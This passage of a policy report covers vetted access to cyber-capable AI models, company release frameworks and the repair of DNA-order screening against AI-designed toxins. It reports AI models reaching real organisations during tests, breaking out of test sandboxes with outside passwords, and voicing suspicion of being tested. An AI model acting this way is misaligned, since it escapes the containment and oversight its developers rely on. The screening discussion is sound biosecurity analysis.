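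The head start therefore helped most where one organisation owned the code, had engineers to fix it and could send updates automatically. It helped less with the open-source components that many such organisations also depend on.

### Vetted access

Restricted access lets defenders use the abilities that the classifiers block. In August Anthropic added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, its code-scanning product, and announced a $35 million fund for open-source software, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. The Next Web (2026) pointed out that a fund paid in model usage mainly helps projects that already have people to run the model.

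Anthropic expanded access in October by letting security teams apply for one of three levels. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's public models block most cybersecurity work, including legitimate work, and that defenders need a way around these blocks. Defense Access covers tasks such as investigating a break-in or analysing malware. Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on a client's systems. Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access, which has the fewest safeguards.

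Anthropic tested the levels by giving Opus 5.5 the same 50 cybersecurity tasks under each set of safeguards:

| Access | Tasks blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | No figure |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |
| No safeguards at all | 0 | 34 |

The classifiers made no difference on this test at the Red Team level. Protection at that level depends on Anthropic choosing the right customers and on those customers guarding their accounts. A criminal who stole a Red Team login would have nearly the full capability until Anthropic noticed.

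The number of users matters for the same reason. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Anthropic can examine 200 applicants closely, but a programme a thousand times larger would need quicker checks, and each approval would add another way for access to leak.

### OpenAI's restricted models

OpenAI has also combined public safeguards with vetted access. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme began in February 2026, two months before Glasswing, and The Next Web describes it as built on the same logic as Anthropic's. The main difference that spring was that OpenAI had not withheld a model from the public to give defenders a head start.

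OpenAI had done something closer to that with Voice Engine, a model that could imitate a speaker from a 15-second recording. It described the model in March 2024 but let only a small group of partners use it. The partners had to get the original speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. OpenAI added a watermark and monitored how the partners used the model. It said it would use what it learned to decide whether and how to release the model widely, and it urged banks to stop using voices to confirm customers' identity. A year later Voice Engine was still in limited preview.

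Anthropic went from withholding Mythos Preview to releasing Fable in nine weeks, largely because it could build the missing safeguard itself. OpenAI was waiting partly for banks, lawmakers and the public, and couldn't set a deadline for them. It also had a harder technical problem. A request to write an exploit at least looks suspicious, but a classifier can't tell from a request to clone a voice whether the speaker agreed, so the developer has to check the speaker's consent.

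Voice Engine's restrictions had less effect as other companies sold similar tools, several of which required little more than a ticked box as proof of consent. OpenAI avoided contributing directly to the harm, but its restrictions did not protect banks that had put off changing their identity checks. The delay was still useful as a warning, since OpenAI had told banks that such tools were coming.

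### Release conditions in company safety frameworks

Under most developers' safety frameworks, a model that reaches a dangerous level of ability must have certain safeguards before release. A promised countermeasure then becomes a condition of release, provided the company follows the rule.

The early rules were fairly strict. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic said it would not deploy a model at its third risk level if expert testers could still show any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from the same year, allowed deployment only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower.

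Later versions leave more to judgment. OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before the company releases a model with "High" capability. An internal group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who decide. Before general release, Google DeepMind similarly requires an internal body to approve a safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptable. Marginal-risk clauses and Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite loosened the rules further.

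Flexibility is reasonable because nobody writing a rule in 2023 could have known which tests would be informative in 2026, and perfect resistance to jailbreaks may be unattainable. If Anthropic had applied its original wording to cyberattacks, the British institute's partial success might have been enough to block Fable, even though its safeguards were better than those on any earlier public model. But flexibility makes it hard to say that a company has broken its rule.

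Anthropic's best-known act of restraint, withholding Mythos Preview, was voluntary. The company wrote in the system card, a document describing the model's abilities and risks, that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this. Anthropic withheld the model because of its hacking ability. The company's decision nine weeks later that the safeguards were good enough was also voluntary.

The suspension led Anthropic to promise on 30 June that it would give government testers early access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security. The testers will also get the accompanying safeguards and can try to break them before release. This is better than Anthropic evaluating its own work, but the company didn't promise to wait for the testers' approval. It also called for binding rules that apply equally to all leading developers, which would reduce the worry that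 a careful company will lose customers to a careless one.

### Later models

Anthropic kept the arrangement for its next models. By October it was selling Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 to the public with classifiers that blocked most cybersecurity work, and reserving Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in the autumn. The classifiers have remained in use after the launch they were built for, unlike OpenAI's 2023 text detector or the marks on Sora's videos.

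Misuse is only one of the dangers. The Next Web reported that Anthropic disclosed in July that three of its models had reached real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, without any outsider asking them to. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside a deliberately weakened test environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But its outputs also mentioned suspicion of being tested more often than those of other recent Claude models, which makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

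Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, because these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

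OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The risk from internal use was less of a concern with Mythos Preview in April, when the main fear was that criminals would get hold of the model. A classifier that blocks strangers' requests for exploits offers little protection against a model that breaks out of its test environment unprompted.

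## Protein design: repairing DNA-order screening before publication

Nobody can block requests to an AI protein design tool that people have already downloaded, the way Anthropic can block biology requests to Fable. But somebody still has to make the protein, and laboratories usually start by ordering the DNA that encodes it. The company that makes the DNA can check the order regardless of which tool produced the design, and without the customer's cooperation.

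### How companies screen orders

*Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes two checks that a company makes when it screens DNA orders. Software compares the requested sequence with a database of known toxins, pathogens and other sequences of concern. It compares both the DNA and the protein it encodes, and flags close matches for further review. The company also checks who the customer is, where they work and whether their stated purpose is plausible.

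Industry built most of the DNA-order screening system. After researchers made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002, private developers wrote screening software that gene synthesis companies could use voluntarily, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). Government databases of dangerous agents aren't organised by sequence, so an industry body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, took on the job of compiling a shared sequence database.

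The software relies on dangerous sequences resembling something in the database. AI design tools make this less reliable, because they can propose a protein with much the same shape as a known one but a very different sequence. This ability has good uses. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* notes that researchers have already designed proteins that bind to the influenza virus and the virus that causes COVID-19. But the software might miss a redesigned toxin that is still poisonous.

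### From private warning to publication

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began to study this possibility in autumn 2023 while preparing for a workshop on AI safety at the University of Washington. He and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used public AI tools to design variants of the poison ricin. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, they then asked two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, to check whether their screening would catch the designs. The screening did not detect the variants.

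Horvitz told MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2025), that Greg McKelvey, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council, read the draft paper at the workshop that October and advised against distributing it.

Horvitz's team then followed the model of coordinated disclosure and consulted Microsoft's security staff on how to handle an unknown flaw. They told a small group of DNA suppliers, makers of screening software, biosecurity organisations and policymakers. The group spent ten months confidentially testing the software and developing patches. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says the team delayed public disclosure until the patches were "in place and widely adopted".

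The public first learned of the weakness from a preprint in December 2024, about 14 months after the workshop. *Science* published the full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), on 2 October 2025. Project Zero's deadline would have required disclosure much sooner, but this team had no reluctant vendor to press because employees of the software makers were on the team and co-authored the paper.

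### Detection before and after the patches

In the full study, which was much larger than the ricin test, the team ran about 75,000 designs through four screening programs. According to a press account quoted in Schneier's *The AI-Designed Bioweapon Arms Race*, two programs did fairly well, one had mixed results and one let most of the designs through. eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* puts one program's detection rate at about 23%. The makers of three of the four programs then updated their software.

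eWeek reports that average detection rose to 72%, but the preprint *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* reports a final average of 97%. The 97% covers only the designs that computer predictions rated as more likely to keep working like the original protein. Many of the other designs would probably have folded into a different shape, and the software tended to miss those both before and after the patches. The 97% is therefore the better guide to safety, as long as the predictions are right.

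That leaves about 3% of the more worrying designs undetected. This gap is harder to exploit than the same gap in a text detector, because a DNA order goes to a company that knows the customer's name and address. If each design had an independent 3% chance of getting through, someone ordering them at random would set off an average of about 32 flags before one passed (0.97/0.03). An attacker who knew in advance which designs would pass could avoid those flags, which is a good reason to keep the list of misses private.

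The study was entirely computational, and nobody made any of the redesigned toxins. A protein that looks right on a computer may not work in a cell. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, a follow-up paper by Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), cites a later laboratory study that used harmless proteins as stand-ins. That study suggested that the design tools tested may not be good enough to make a protein that both works and evades the patched software. The original weakness may therefore have been less dangerous than the detection rates alone implied.

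The follow-up, published in July 2026, also retested the four programs on a harder case, in which an attacker orders a gene in pieces. The team cut 5,505 of the sequences into short fragments and ran the programs on them. Two programs still detected the fragments reliably without changes. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous fragments and the other flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better.

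This is encouraging, though the retest was easier than it sounds. Apart from the natural originals, the team used only designs that at least three of the four programs had flagged when screening them as complete sequences. The results therefore provide little evidence about the designs that the programs had missed the first time.

Wittmann and colleagues expect the patches to become less effective as design tools improve. They would prefer to replace them with software that predicts what a protein does, whatever it looks like. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes starting with toxins, the easiest case, before moving to the more complicated ways pathogens cause disease. As of July 2026, no such software was ready to screen real orders.

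Google DeepMind has tried another approach, SynthID Bio, which NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes as a proof of concept for watermarking AI-designed proteins without impairing their function. Like image watermarks, it can't help with tools whose developers don't add it.

### Why repair was possible

Only a small group needed to act. Four software makers could improve screening at every DNA supplier that used their products, whereas Project Glasswing depended on thousands of software maintainers. The researchers could also meet the people in charge, including the chief executives of the two suppliers that ran the first test.

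These companies had good reasons to cooperate. A supplier that shipped a toxin gene to a poisoner would suffer for it, and so might the whole industry. The repair also required no changes from their honest customers. Horvitz imagined screening software that updates in the background, as Windows does, while suppliers keep taking orders.

The team also had a repeatable test. It could run the same designs through the old and new software and measure the change. But some of the people who reported the improvement work for the companies whose software improved, so independent tests would make the 97% figure more convincing.

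DNA suppliers also have time to deal with mistakes, because they deliver in days. A person can look at a flagged order and ask the customer about it. A false alarm usually causes a laboratory only some delay.

None of this protected anyone before the patches arrived. The AI design tools were already public when Horvitz began, and the team withheld only its evidence that the tools could defeat screening. The unprotected period began when the tools became good enough to do that, and the developers who released them had no patch ready. By keeping its evidence secret, the team avoided advertising the weakness and making the period more dangerous.

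Even this protection was limited. Jake Beal, a scientist at the screening developer RTX BBN, reasoned that anyone who could repeat the experiment within hours was close enough to the problem to be told about it. He said there was "no point in trying to erect a door behind them". Secrecy mainly kept the idea from people who would not have thought of it or could not have carried it out alone. Shevlane and Dafoe thought publication helped this group most.

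### Restricting the data

Before publishing in Science, the team consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts about what to release. Some wanted everything published, so that other researchers could reproduce the results and build on them. Others feared that the methods and the record of failures would help attackers.

Horvitz replies to the first group that restricted access still allows replication. The paper is public, but the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, holds the sensitive data and code. It sorts them into tiers by how dangerous they could be. Researchers who want access give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of experts reviews each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality.

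Under the plan, IBBIS can also declassify material once the risk has passed, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft funded an endowment to keep the programme running indefinitely. Microsoft believes this is the first time a leading scientific journal has formally endorsed tiered access as a way to handle dangerous information.

This arrangement gives researchers more independence than OpenAI's GPT-2 partnerships did. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) calls IBBIS a neutral third party. That is mostly fair, although one of the paper's authors worked there and Microsoft provided the endowment. Horvitz's reply works better for established scientists, because someone without a university or company affiliation may struggle to satisfy the committee. An outsider who doubts the 97% figure also needs the committee's permission to check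 it.

The follow-up paper keeps its detailed data behind the same controls and identifies the four software makers only by number. Attackers therefore can't use the paper to find the weakest program, but DNA suppliers can't use it to choose the best one either, and the maker of the weakest program faces less public pressure to improve it.

### Who has to screen

A patch does nothing at a company that doesn't screen orders. IFP's strategy *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (June 2026) concludes that two decades of voluntary measures have not produced enough coverage or good enough screening. It estimates that roughly 80% of commercial suppliers must screen to reduce the risk meaningfully, provided attackers can't tell which suppliers don't. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) sets a goal of more than 80% by 2030.

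Suppose 80% of suppliers screen orders with software that catches 97% of dangerous designs, and an attacker picks a supplier at random. Screening would stop about 78% of dangerous orders (0.8 × 0.97). Perfect software would raise this to 80%, while getting every supplier to use the existing software would raise it to 97%. Now that the patches exist, wider adoption would help much more than better accuracy, at least until the design tools improve.

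The 2024 US framework made screening a condition of federal research funding and relied mainly on suppliers to vouch for themselves. A May 2025 executive order required agencies to revise or replace it. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. The new policy takes effect in phases and won't be fully in force until October 2027.

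Once it is, anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from approved suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with a program that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST itself will attack the screening programs to see how well they work, which should provide some of the independent testing that the Science study lacked.

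| Who or what | Position under the US policy, once in force |
|---|---|
| Laboratories with federal life sciences funding | Must buy from approved suppliers; violations can cost up to five years of funding |
| Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals | No duty |
| Suppliers that want federally funded customers | Must screen orders and check customers |
| Suppliers with only private customers | No duty |
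| New benchtop machines that print DNA, if sold to federally funded laboratories | Must refuse jobs that a verified program hasn't authorised, with limited offline exceptions |
| Benchtop machines already in use | Not covered; the policy encourages makers to offer trade-ins |

The last row comes from Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, one of three biosecurity specialists whose views Wang Fang (2026) reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Gronvall also pointed out that people can modify DNA without ordering it and wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but thought the 50-nucleotide minimum left a gap. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly.

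Enforcement also conflicts somewhat with deterrence. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the government will publish a list of approved suppliers, which federally funded laboratories need. But IFP's 80% estimate depends on attackers not knowing which suppliers screen, and a public list makes that easier to guess. Suppliers missing from the list may still screen, so attackers would still face some uncertainty.

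*Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* reports that Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have also put forward guidance or legislation on screening. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) suggests that American rules could spread further because foreign suppliers want access to American customers. That incentive is weaker for a supplier with no federally funded customers.

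Major American DNA companies have endorsed a law that would require screening across the whole US market. Their reasons are commercial as well as safety-related, since firms that skip screening can undercut those that pay for it. In June 2026, scientists, security experts and former White House officials used GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) to call for mandatory screening. Bills are before both houses of Congress, and NTI wants legislators to combine them into one law that covers every supplier and directs NIST to test screening programs against AI-designed sequences.
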